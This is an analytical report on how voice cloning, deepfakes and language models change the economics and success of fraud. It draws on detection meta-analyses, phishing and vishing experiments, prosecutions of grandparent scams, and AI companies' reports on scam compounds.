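People are no better at judging faces. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people correctly judged 53 per cent of images, 57 per cent of videos and 62 per cent of audio clips. The review has also circulated as *As good as chance*, a title slightly too strong for the audio result. The audio average comes from only eight results, and its confidence interval of 38 to 83 per cent includes both pure guessing and the 70 per cent that Mai's listeners managed overall. A newer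 pooled analysis of still faces only, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), put accuracy at 56.1 per cent across 36 studies, which is above chance but not by enough to protect people.

A synthetic voice may also be more convincing than a human mimic's. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested 2,215 people on real and fabricated political speeches. Participants found the same fabricated videos harder to spot when the audio was synthetic than when it came from a voice actor. That fits the guess that a human mimic would have struggled to impersonate Fideuram's lawyer.

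Training helps a little at best. Mai's listeners improved only slightly after hearing five examples of synthetic speech. Diel's team found that accuracy averaged 65 per cent in experiments that tried to improve detection with feedback, AI assistance or exaggerated flaws, so people were still wrong about a third of the time. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed such efforts in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found mixed results. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not improve their answers.

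### What the laboratory leaves out

In most of these tests, about half the clips were fake and the participants were looking for fakes. Fakes are rarer in real life, where people usually aren't listening for them. Suppose a family receives 1,000 calls that seem to come from relatives, and one is a fraud. If they judged voices as Mai's listeners did, they would have a 73 per cent chance of catching the fraud, but they would also reject about 320 genuine calls. That would be impractical, so people sensibly assume that a familiar voice is genuine, which helps the fraudster. Barrington's team adds that its volunteers gave the voice their full attention, which people on a real call may not do.

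A poor phone line could help either the caller or the person being called. It hides the metallic sound of a bad clone, but it also removes some of the detail that helps a mother recognise her son's voice. Fear and hurry seem to favour the caller more clearly, because people listen for less time. Barrington's listeners judged longer clips better than shorter ones, and unscripted speech better than read sentences, so the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That is sensible advice, but perhaps weaker than it looks. Their follow-up, with 30 people, could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. The researchers also generated the clones' speech from written transcripts, whereas a criminal using live voice conversion would add his own natural hesitations. In the experiment on identity, longer clips also made people more likely to answer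 "same person".

The largest gap in these experiments is that most listeners were judging strangers, whereas a parent knows far more exactly how a child sounds. Somoray and colleagues list familiarity with the person among the things that influence detection. However, Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, finds that a voice with a timbre like that of someone we know lowers our defences. Both could be true. A mother who would notice a flaw if she were listening for one might miss it when she hears what sounds like her daughter crying. An experiment that recreated that distress could settle the question, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve it.

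### The grandchild in jail

Criminals have long posed as relatives in trouble to get money. *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in August 2025, describes one version. Prosecutors allege that call centres in the Dominican Republic employed "openers", who read from a script and posed as a grandchild who had been in an accident. A "closer" then rang as the grandchild's lawyer and asked for money. Couriers collected the cash, often by sending rideshare drivers who did not know what they were carrying. The callers sometimes rang again to say there had been a mix-up, or that a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84 and total losses of over $5 million. Prosecutors did not allege in this account that the callers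 used AI.

The larger Canadian case is similar. In February 2025 a grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians over calls from the Montreal area that allegedly took more than $21 million from elderly Americans between the summer of 2021 and June 2024. According to the IRS announcement *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025), the callers claimed to be a relative whom police had arrested after a car crash. A fake attorney followed, often citing a "gag order" that forbade the victim to tell the family. Someone posing as a bail bondsman then came to the door to collect the cash. Michigan Public's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* (2025), an NPR report on the indictment, adds that the callers worked from spreadsheets with details such as age and household income.

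Neither the announcement nor NPR's report includes an allegation that this ring cloned voices. NPR mentions only near the end that "some perpetrators" of such scams now do so. But *Incident 973* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists the ring as having allegedly used cloned voices of grandchildren, and links to NPR's report among others. An editor may have mistaken a general warning for an allegation, much as some newspapers did with the Milan frauds.

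In November 2025 a grand jury indicted seven more people over the same calls, in an indictment made public in May 2026. The IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar "grandparent scam"* (2026) again contains nothing about AI. Prosecutors rarely need to mention AI, so its absence is only weak evidence that the callers didn't use it, but the calls began in 2021, before cheap cloning services were common. An earlier ring used the same story of a grandchild's car accident to take over $3 million from hundreds of victims between August 2020 and May 2021, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2025).

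### How much the voice explains

These gangs succeeded without the right voice because their script kept victims from checking it. Police in Ottawa warned that callers cry to make the voice hard to recognise, so that the victim will "fill in the blanks", as MTL Blog, a Montreal news site, reported. The supposed grandchild soon hands over to a lawyer, whose voice the victim has never heard, and the gag order discourages the victim from calling anyone who might know better. Another Canadian group left out the grandchild, and its callers posed as police officers or lawyers and said a relative was in custody. Hamilton Police's *Project Sharp* reports that this group took about $739,000 from 126 victims in under three months of 2024.

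The cases of alleged cloning look less different from these than the headlines suggest. In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from a stranger who said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She then heard what she took to be her daughter, in a panic, saying she loved her and was scared, before the sound cut off. Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she rang her daughter, she learned that she had been at work throughout. Arshad presents this as voice cloning, but the only evidence given is that the mother recognised a few seconds of sobbing, the kind of sound that Ottawa's callers used to disguise a voice.

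A Montreal family had somewhat better grounds for suspecting a cloned voice. In CTV News's *'The voice was almost identical'*, Bruno Aiezza said his mother had taken a call from a supposed grandson who needed $7,000 for bail. The caller said "Yeah, it's me, nonna. Giordano", pronounced the name exactly as the real grandson does and used his nicknames. These details are harder to explain by crying and guesswork. The nicknames, though, must have come from research or from something the family let slip, since a voice model could not have supplied them.

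A clone probably does make the scam more effective. It could win over people who would have noticed a wrong voice, and it lets the false relative talk for longer. It might also fool victims like Del Mastro, who know the person's voice too well to fall for a vague imitation. But we don't know how many people hung up in these cases, so nobody can calculate how much a clone raises the success rate. The losses give only a rough indication. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to the FBI for 2025 from distress scams that involved voice cloning, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The Dominican call centres allegedly used a written script to take about as much from some 400 people. The FBI's figure is surely too low, because many victims don't report the crime or know that a voice was synthetic.

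Cloning also takes work that the old method doesn't. A call centre with a spreadsheet of ages and incomes can ring anyone on it, but a gang that clones voices must find a recording of the right grandchild and match it to the right telephone number. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in November 2026 that some scammers gather family details from social media (CyberSec24, *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams*, 2026). If software can do that matching as cheaply as Heiding's tool researched its phishing targets, most of the extra work would disappear, and call centres would have a reason to switch to cloning.

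Even if cloned voices explain few of the losses so far, recognising a voice now fails the control test whenever the speaker has recordings online. Listening harder does not fix this, because people who try mostly end up doubting genuine callers as well. Recognising a face in a still image fails the test too. Live video is less settled, because the figures in the Arup call may never have answered a question, but the 57 per cent average for video gives little reason for confidence. A relative who wants to be sure now needs something a recording cannot supply, such as an agreed code word or a call to the person's own number.

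## Do language models make scams cheaper or more convincing?

A cloned voice or a faked face helps a criminal impersonate a particular person. Many frauds depend more on conversation, which includes a first message, answers to the victim's doubts, and reassurance that can go on for weeks. LLMs can produce all of this, and they might persuade people who would have resisted a human scammer or do the same persuading for less money. Ten years before ChatGPT existed, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out why the price of conversation matters so much.

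### Why scam emails are implausible

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why scammers offer a share of a West African fortune in emails that most people easily recognise as ridiculous. On one website that collects these emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent mentioned a different West African country. The senders invent the stolen millions and corrupt officials, so they could also invent an address in Switzerland.

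Herley's explanation is that most of the scammer's work begins when someone replies. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, sometimes with phone calls. Someone who goes along with the story for two weeks and then backs out takes as much work as a victim and pays nothing. Herley calls these people false positives, the term doctors use for healthy patients who test positive for a disease. A ridiculous email discourages them from replying. A more believable one would bring in more victims, but also so many doubters that the scammer's profit would fall.

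We can write this as a simple condition. Let p be the chance that a person who replies will eventually pay, G the amount the scammer gains if they do, and c the cost of the conversation. Pursuing the reply pays when

p × G > c

or, put another way, when p is greater than c ÷ G. (Herley subtracts the cost from the gain first, which gives the same threshold in a slightly different form.)

Suppose G is $2,000. If a human conversation costs $20, the cost per attempt in one of Herley's examples, the scammer needs more than 1 per cent of his conversations to end in payment. If an automated conversation costs $0.50, the threshold falls to 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000.

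### Who becomes worth the trouble

To illustrate the effect of this lower threshold with invented numbers, suppose that 11,100 people might reply to a scammer and that they fall into three groups.

| Group | People | Chance that each pays | Victims | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.50 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very credulous | 100 | 5% | 5 | $8,000 | $9,950 |
| Unwary | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | −$10,000 | $9,500 |
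| Fairly careful | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 | −$190,000 | $5,000 |

If a scammer pays $20 per conversation, it is only worth talking to very credulous people, and he finds five victims. When the price falls to $0.50, it is worth talking to everybody, and he finds fifteen. The lower price leads to ten more victims, even though the conversations are no more persuasive and people are no more gullible.

The scammer also no longer has a reason to send a ridiculous email. Each doubter now costs him 50 cents, so he can afford to send a believable message that attracts many of them. This removes a warning sign that many people rely on, even though the underlying lie is the same.

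Cheaper conversations also make smaller sums worth stealing. If 1 per cent of conversations end in payment, a scammer who spends $20 on each must take $2,000 per victim to break even, but one who spends $0.50 needs only $50. People with very little in the bank would lose the partial protection their poverty has given them.

Cheap conversations also make the business less risky to start. In Herley's example, a scammer has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and finds one victim per thousand attempts on average. He has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before he finds anyone. At 50 cents an attempt, the same budget buys 20,000 attempts, and he is almost certain to find at least one victim. The failed attempts also help him learn whom to target. Herley argued that a scammer has to find many victims before he can learn what likely victims look like, and that when victims are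 rare he can't afford to find them. That obstacle mostly disappears once a failure costs 50 cents.

Herley also proposed a defence: giving scammers more false positives. Volunteers called scam-baiters already did this by drawing scammers into pointless correspondence, and O2's Daisy now automates it. Decoys make real victims a smaller share of replies, and Herley calculated that when victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of a thousand or more. This works because the scammer's time is worth more than the decoy's. But if both sides use LLMs, a decoy conversation costs the scammer and the defender a few cents each.

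The illustration overstates the benefit of automation a little, because c covers everything the scammer must do to get paid. If a person has to take over at the end of 2 per cent of conversations, at $20 each, the average cost rises to $0.90 and the threshold to 0.045 per cent, still far below 1 per cent. The gang also needs bank accounts to receive the money, which an LLM doesn't provide. And p won't stay fixed, because people will probably become more suspicious of all approaches if everyone receives forty times as many.

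### Clicks on tailored emails

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the final account of a 2024 experiment in which AI emails drew as many clicks as emails by human experts. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities with a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The click rate was 54 per cent for tailored emails written entirely by AI, 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 56 per cent for AI emails that a person could correct, and 12 per cent for ordinary spam. The models date from 2024, so these results are out of date.

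Each group had only about 25 people, so chance could hide a real difference of twenty points between the AI and the experts. The comparison was also not quite even, because the experts wrote one email advertising research posts and sent it to their whole group, while the AI searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a separate email. Since one good email did as well as 25 tailored ones, tailoring may have added little among students and academics, who have a lot in common. The researchers plausibly expect a single email to do worse with a larger, more mixed group, but they didn't test this.

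The main difference was time. In a trial with four targets, researching a person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes. The AI did the same job for about four cents. The 2024 version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, uses these figures to estimate profit. It assumes that a successful phish earns $136. Nobody has a good figure for how many clicks lead to money, so it borrows rates from legitimate online marketing, from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent, with 2.35 per cent in the middle.

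At the middle rate, an email brings in about $1.70 whether an expert or an AI writes it, so the AI's whole advantage comes from the time it saves. An expert spends half an hour on each email and makes about $3.50 an hour, less than the average Russian wage of $5.47 used as the alternative. A criminal who spends a minute on each AI email makes about $95 an hour more than that wage. Building the system takes an estimated 260 hours of skilled work, so a criminal needs about 10,000 targets to break even at the middle rate and about 54,000 at the lowest.

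The researchers acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and that high profits may last only until people and companies adapt. If the click leads to a page that steals a password, the remaining work might be short. In APP fraud, though, the criminal still has to talk the victim into making a payment, and Herley thought that labour was the deciding factor. The experiment therefore shows that AI makes a well-researched first contact much cheaper, but it provides little evidence about the cost of the conversation that follows.

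In 2025, Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They sent 268 emails, and 12 people clicked, which is 11 per cent of the volunteers but 4.5 per cent of the emails. They sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether AI is better or worse than a person at deceiving older people. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. One of those who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

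### The largest test of tailoring

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested tailored emails on a much larger scale. They worked with a German university that regularly sends its staff fake phishing emails as training, and targeted 7,741 people. An automated system searched the web for each address, wrote a short profile of anyone it could find and then wrote them an email. The researchers measured success only by clicks.

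Ten per cent of the people who got a tailored AI email clicked on it, compared with 3.7 per cent for a generic email written by an LLM and 4.1 per cent for one written by a person. A senior researcher with the same information as the AI also wrote emails to 100 people by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Of those recipients, 24.2 per cent clicked, more than twice the rate for the tailored AI emails.

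The researchers conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but that figure compares different kinds of people. Only staff whom the search could find received tailored emails, while most of the generic emails went to staff it couldn't find. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random 600 of the findable staff, half of whom got the one written by the LLM. Of those 300, between 5.6 and 7.6 per cent clicked, depending on how much the search had found about them. Tailoring raised clicks by about half compared with that group, and roughly doubled them compared with the generic email written by a person. These groups are small and the estimates are rough, but they are a fairer measure of what tailoring adds.

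More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Only 6.3 per cent of the people with the most public information clicked, about half the rate of everyone else who got a tailored AI email. The researchers compared profiles with emails and found that an LLM with a lot of material tended to paraphrase it and stray from the details. These people may also be warier, since they clicked a little less on the LLM's generic email too.

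The study probably underestimates what a criminal could do now. The university had trained its staff before and warned them that an exercise was coming. The researchers also used small models on their own machine, partly for privacy. When they briefly tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles. The small models wrote worse emails than the human researcher, but they were much cheaper, at about 3 cents per email, or 30 cents per click. At the Russian wage that Heiding's team used, the human researcher's seven minutes would cost about 64 cents, or $2.60 per click, which is about nine times as much.

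Two other studies asked people to rate emails rather than trying to deceive them. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had 180 American workers rate AI phishing emails that used four levels of personal detail. The lowest level used only the person's workplace, and the highest added their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, people rated the emails just 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that they said they would click rose by 28 per cent. Wrong or vague details made people more suspicious. Everyone knew the emails were fake, so they were guessing whether they would click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people rated LLM emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database, but it also measured only impressions.

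### Seven days with a false friend

Most of the cost of a romance or investment scam is in the weeks of conversation, and email is a small part of it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied what they call romance-baiting, in which a stranger becomes the victim's friend or lover over weeks of messages, then introduces them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. The team interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them trafficking survivors who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

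In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent of the workers made first contact and built trust, mostly from scripts, before passing victims to senior staff who extracted the money. The researchers say LLMs could readily take over the scripted work. But the 87 per cent is a head count from a single operation, and it doesn't show that LLMs can do the work as well as people.

The insiders also said that gangs already used LLMs to translate and polish messages, but had not automated whole conversations because trafficked labour was still cheaper than running a model throughout. A worker in a compound handles dozens of conversations at once, often under coercion, so a gang's cost per conversation could be much lower than the $20 in the illustration, in which case AI would save it much less. Gangs do have to house their workers and buy protection from local authorities, and the researchers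 expect raids and falling model prices to push gangs towards automation. The saving is probably larger for a lone scammer, who relies on his own time.

The team ran a week-long experiment to test whether an LLM could build trust. Twenty-two people spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an LLM. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent did so for the LLM and 18 per cent for the human, or ten people and four. Participants also gave the LLM higher trust scores and sent it most of their messages.

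This is the best evidence that an AI can be more persuasive than a person in a long conversation, but it has several limitations. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game for the human and a productivity tool for the LLM, and some people may have preferred one kind of app. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and the researchers expect real scammers to do better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The insiders said that gangs have their most skilled people persuade victims to send money, and no one in the experiment tried to do that.

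One participant described the LLM as a very good listener who was interested in everything they said. An LLM can give every victim that much attention, whereas a worker with dozens of conversations has to ration it. The AI may therefore have been more convincing partly because its attention costs so little, which makes it harder to separate "more convincing" from "cheaper" in long conversations than in emails.

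### Automated phone calls

The main experiments with automated phone calls date from 2024, so they are also out of date. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) found that AI agents could carry out the steps of common phone scams and try again when the victim gave them wrong information. The study did not test whether the agents could persuade anyone.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested how persuasive an AI system could be at vishing, or phishing by voice. The study asked 240 people to play an employee of an invented company, and the AI talked to them by phone to get confidential information. Overall, 52 per cent gave it away. Warnings evidently helped, as the figure was 77 per cent among people who had no warning and 33 per cent among those who had just received the strongest one.

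The information was fictional, so participants had nothing to lose by being helpful, and there was no human caller for comparison. The cost figures are more useful. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned people. Multiplying each figure by its success rate gives about 38 cents per call in both cases, so 50 cents was already a realistic cost in 2024 for at least a short automated conversation.

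*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) criticises this line of work for measuring how often calls succeed and what they cost, but not how people perceive the voices. That is a little unfair to Figueiredo's team, who found that 68 per cent of participants thought their call was realistic. But finding a call realistic in a role-play doesn't show that someone would trust the caller with real money.

Some researchers now study scams without human participants. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether LLMs will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace. Models play both sides of every conversation, and no money moves. This is a safe way to learn what a model will do, but a model paying in a simulation is weak evidence about what a person would do.

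| Experiment | People | What counted as success | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, run in 2024 | 101 | Clicking a link | AI 54%, human experts 54%, spam 12% | Only about 25 people in each group |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older people | Clicking a link | 11% of people, 4.5% of emails | No human-written emails |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | Clicking a link | Tailored by AI 10.0%, tailored by a human 24.2%, generic about 4% | Staff had a warning; small models |
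| Francia and colleagues | 180 workers | Saying they would click | Odds up 28% for each level of detail | Everyone knew the emails were fake |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Installing a harmless app | AI 46%, human 18% | Very few people; amateur scammers |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 | Giving away invented data | 52% | Nothing to lose; no human caller |

### Better, or as good and cheaper?

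For a single email, the experiments suggest that AI was at best as good as a skilled person, and in the largest test it was clearly worse. It was far cheaper in both cases. AI did better than people only in week-long conversations, in a study of 22 participants that compared it with amateurs.

None of these researchers measured how many people lost money, because taking it would have been unethical. Clicks are a poor substitute. Tailored AI emails drew clicks from 54 per cent of Heiding's volunteers but 10 per cent of recipients at the German university, which shows how much the result depends on who the people are and what they expect. Victims also have most of their chances to back out after they click. If tailored emails attract more clicks from people who then back out (Herley's false positives), a scammer who has to talk to those people himself might make less money.

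The experiments on people that name their models used ones from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are considerably more capable. It is reasonable to guess that a current model writes a better phishing email than most professionals, but this was not tested in any of these experiments.

### A different lie for each person

Until recently, scammers mostly saved carefully researched lies for valuable targets, because the research took half an hour. Now that such a lie costs three or four cents, they can target anyone with a public profile. The lies are still familiar ones, as the emails in these experiments offered research posts and conference invitations, and the false friend offered friendship. The answer to the deception test is therefore no. The answer to the cost test is yes, though gangs who use forced labour save less than others.

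The control test is harder, because some protections depended on tailoring being expensive. One is that different people fall for different scams. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer with a single large pool of potential victims finds it worth pursuing 34 per cent of them. If the same victims fall into twenty smaller pools, each vulnerable to a different scam, he pursues only about 2 per cent, because each pool is too small to cover the cost of his failures. If an LLM can tailor the lie to each person at almost no cost, he can treat the small pools as one large pool again.

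Email filters that recognise known scams have a similar weakness against a message that only one person receives, because there is no earlier copy to match. Running the same filter more often won't help. When Heiding's team tried to reuse old spam as their control email, many email programs blocked it, often because people had already reported its text or links. Kapoor and colleagues had objected that research on AI phishing ignored the protections in email services. The German study partly addresses this objection, since the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

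Other kinds of filter may do better. In Heiding's 2024 tests, an LLM that judged how suspicious an email looked caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would block real mail. Heiding and Lermen are less optimistic, because a malicious email and a legitimate one can be identical word for word, and criminals can test their drafts on the same models. They prefer systems that verify the sender. Czybik and colleagues likewise note that a filter could have caught their emails by the sender names, which they reused even though each text was unique. Readers face the same problem as filters, since good wording and accurate personal details are no longer evidence of who sent an email.

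## How do organised fraud groups use AI?

Much of the conversation that an LLM could take over now happens in scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers message strangers abroad. South-East Asia has hundreds of them, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of a threat assessment by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Reuters reporter Poppy McPherson writes that syndicates of mostly Chinese origin dominate the region's online fraud. The UNODC estimates that scams of every kind, with or without AI, cost people in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025.

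Some of the workers took the job willingly. Traffickers brought many others from dozens of countries, according to UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute.

### Who supplies a compound

A fraud gang operating from a compound can buy most of what it needs. In eastern Myanmar, armed militias provide the land and the guards. The Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that the US Treasury accuses one of them, the Karen National Army, of leasing land to syndicates and providing security for KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border. Traffickers supply workers and data brokers supply information about targets, the UNODC found in 2025 (OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* repeats the finding). Other groups specialise in moving the money. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering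 Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites an estimate by the tracing firm Chainalysis that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, through nearly 1,800 wallets.

Fraud gangs can buy AI tools, so they don't need to employ anyone who understands the technology. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, found criminals selling other criminals synthetic identities and a bot that wrote romance-scam messages. In June 2026 Google sued a group that it accuses of using Gemini, Google's own model, to build fake bank and postal-service pages. The group allegedly rented its kit to others for $88 a week, according to eWeek's *The Scam Texts Flooding Your Phone Were Built With Google's Own AI*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

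The most detailed study of such suppliers is Di Girolamo's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), written for the Washington non-profit C4ADS. He examined two sets of programs that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines told him or the Associated Press they had used. One translated messages to and from more than 100 languages inside the worker's chat window, and could translate the whole conversation into Chinese for a supervisor. Workers could also give its role-play chatbot facts about a profession, and it would suggest what an engineer or a trader might reply.

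The other set let a worker run accounts on 15 platforms from one screen and send automatic replies. It tracked targets and passed them from one worker to the next, as a sales department does with customers. A companion program took screenshots of the workers' desktops and used AI to write reports on their behaviour.

Di Girolamo studied code, advertising and interviews, which show what the programs could do but not how often anyone used each function. The sellers advertised the programs as marketing software for Chinese firms expanding abroad, so some buyers may have been honest businesses. But the payment methods, hidden ownership and features for evading platform bans make criminals the more likely customers.

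Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, used the translation program. In Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), he describes posing as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and having four days to make each victim fall in love. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out list about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a dairy farmer in Georgia. Supervisors beat him for poor results, and he paid 500,000 rupees (about $5,300) for his release, according to the AI Incident Database.

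Nobody could write to farmers in both countries in their own languages without translation software. Older machine translation could have done part of this, but it produced stilted sentences that people learned to distrust. Translation also lets a gang recruit workers who share no language with the victims or the boss.

### From an advert to the "kill"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of AI use inside one scam. The company banned a group of accounts, very probably based in Cambodia, that were used to run a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia.

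The scammers used ChatGPT to write the agency's advertising, then paid social media companies to show it to men interested in luxury goods. A man who clicked reached a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to Telegram. There, human workers continued the conversation with the help of automated replies. They introduced him to a dating site with profiles of available women and a feed showing invented customers winning prizes.

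Once a victim trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and ChatGPT helped them produce daily reports with estimates of how much they could take from each man at that stage. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, roughly $1,200, to correct an invented data error. (OpenAI's conversion, $12,000, seems to have an extra zero.) When a victim had paid all he could, the scammers blocked him.

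The gang had a lead-generation department, a reception team and a supervisor team. Its Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to talk to their Indonesian-speaking staff. One user, who gave his occupation as "scammer", asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

This scam was most automated at the start, where most conversations lead nowhere, and people took over when a man was ready to pay. This fits Herley's reasoning, since a chatbot can talk to all the doubters at little cost. But OpenAI thinks paid advertising did more than AI to bring in victims. It noticed the same pattern in its political cases, where similar AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending on the account that posted them.

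The Cambodian network that Schneier wrote about, which posed as lovers, investment experts and police, used ChatGPT in much the same way. OpenAI's July report, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), adds that the network's users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and discussed what looked like detention and escape attempts. Another group, described in the February report, posed as lawyers who recover money for fraud victims. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to make false bar-association cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from asking anyone for help.

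### Faces on calls and in adverts

People who meet online have long been able to do a simple check on each other by searching for the other person's photograph or asking for a video call. Scammers used to steal pictures, so a search could find the real owner, but an AI-generated portrait has no original to find.

Face-swapping software makes video calls a less reliable check on identity. It tracks the movements of the person on camera and draws another face over theirs. In October 2024 Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people over romance scams that had taken about $46 million from men across Asia. Police said the group sent generated pictures of women and switched to face-swapping when a target wanted a video call. A person still has to sit in front of the camera and talk, so face-swapping makes the lie more convincing without saving much labour. It nevertheless fails the control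 test, because seeing someone on video used to be reasonable evidence that they existed.

Deepfakes also appear in investment adverts. Criminals take footage of a celebrity, add a cloned voice and adjust the mouth to match, so that the celebrity seems to recommend a trading scheme. The advert leads to a form, and a call centre rings anyone who fills it in. The victim makes a small deposit and watches it appear to grow on a fake trading page. An adviser then urges them to deposit more. Several countries now put duties on the platforms that show such adverts.

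In March 2025, journalists published leaked files from a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, that had defrauded some 6,000 people, many of them in Britain, of about $35 million. The adverts that drew in victims included deepfakes of the consumer journalist Martin Lewis. Outside marketers supplied the names of potential victims, and human callers spoke to them by phone.

Lewis had sued Facebook in 2018 over adverts that used his name and picture without permission, so criminals were inventing his endorsements before they could easily fake footage of him speaking. By the deception test this is an old lie, though a video of Lewis talking is stronger evidence for it. One advert can reach a whole country, so making it with AI saves little per victim, and the phone call is still the expensive part of the fraud.

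### What one AI company can see

The companies' reports are the best evidence of daily AI use because they draw on what scammers typed. But OpenAI sees only its own users. Its July investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers' messages were arriving, and it banned three more accounts after the Associated Press shared information from its own inquiry. Without these tips, OpenAI would presumably have missed the accounts or found them later.

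A gang can also divide its work among several models. Di Girolamo found that the program for watching workers could use more than 20 models and model services, and could switch if one supplier cut it off. Anyone can download some of these models and run them privately, without a company monitoring their use. Resellers also hide customers by passing their requests through accounts in other names.

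The reports also cannot show how much money was at stake. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' own inputs that the fake dating agency dealt with hundreds of men at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify this, and workers with quotas may exaggerate to their supervisors. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its latest ones as the most notable and novel, so the reports cannot show what share of scams involves AI.

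Other companies' accounts are similar. Microsoft warned in April 2025 that criminals were using AI to fill fake online shops with product descriptions and customer reviews. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which covers groups in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, found scammers fitting AI into methods they already had. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse for OpenAI, told reporters that the change was "evolution, not revolution", according to the television station KERO. AI companies have a reason to prefer that description, but it is also the one the cases best support.

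### Do gangs that buy AI earn more?

Chainalysis has tried to measure how AI affects scammers' takings. It traced cryptocurrency payments on public ledgers to identify known scammers who had paid sellers of AI tools, as Investment Executive explains. These operations took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without such payments (Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*). The tools include face-swap software and language models, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*.

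PYMNTS calls the AI-linked scams 4.5 times "more profitable", but the figures are for money taken, before subtracting wages, rent, advertising and the cost of the tools. INTERPOL (2026) also says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable. INTERPOL published in March, two months after Chainalysis, so this is probably the same number and not a second measurement.

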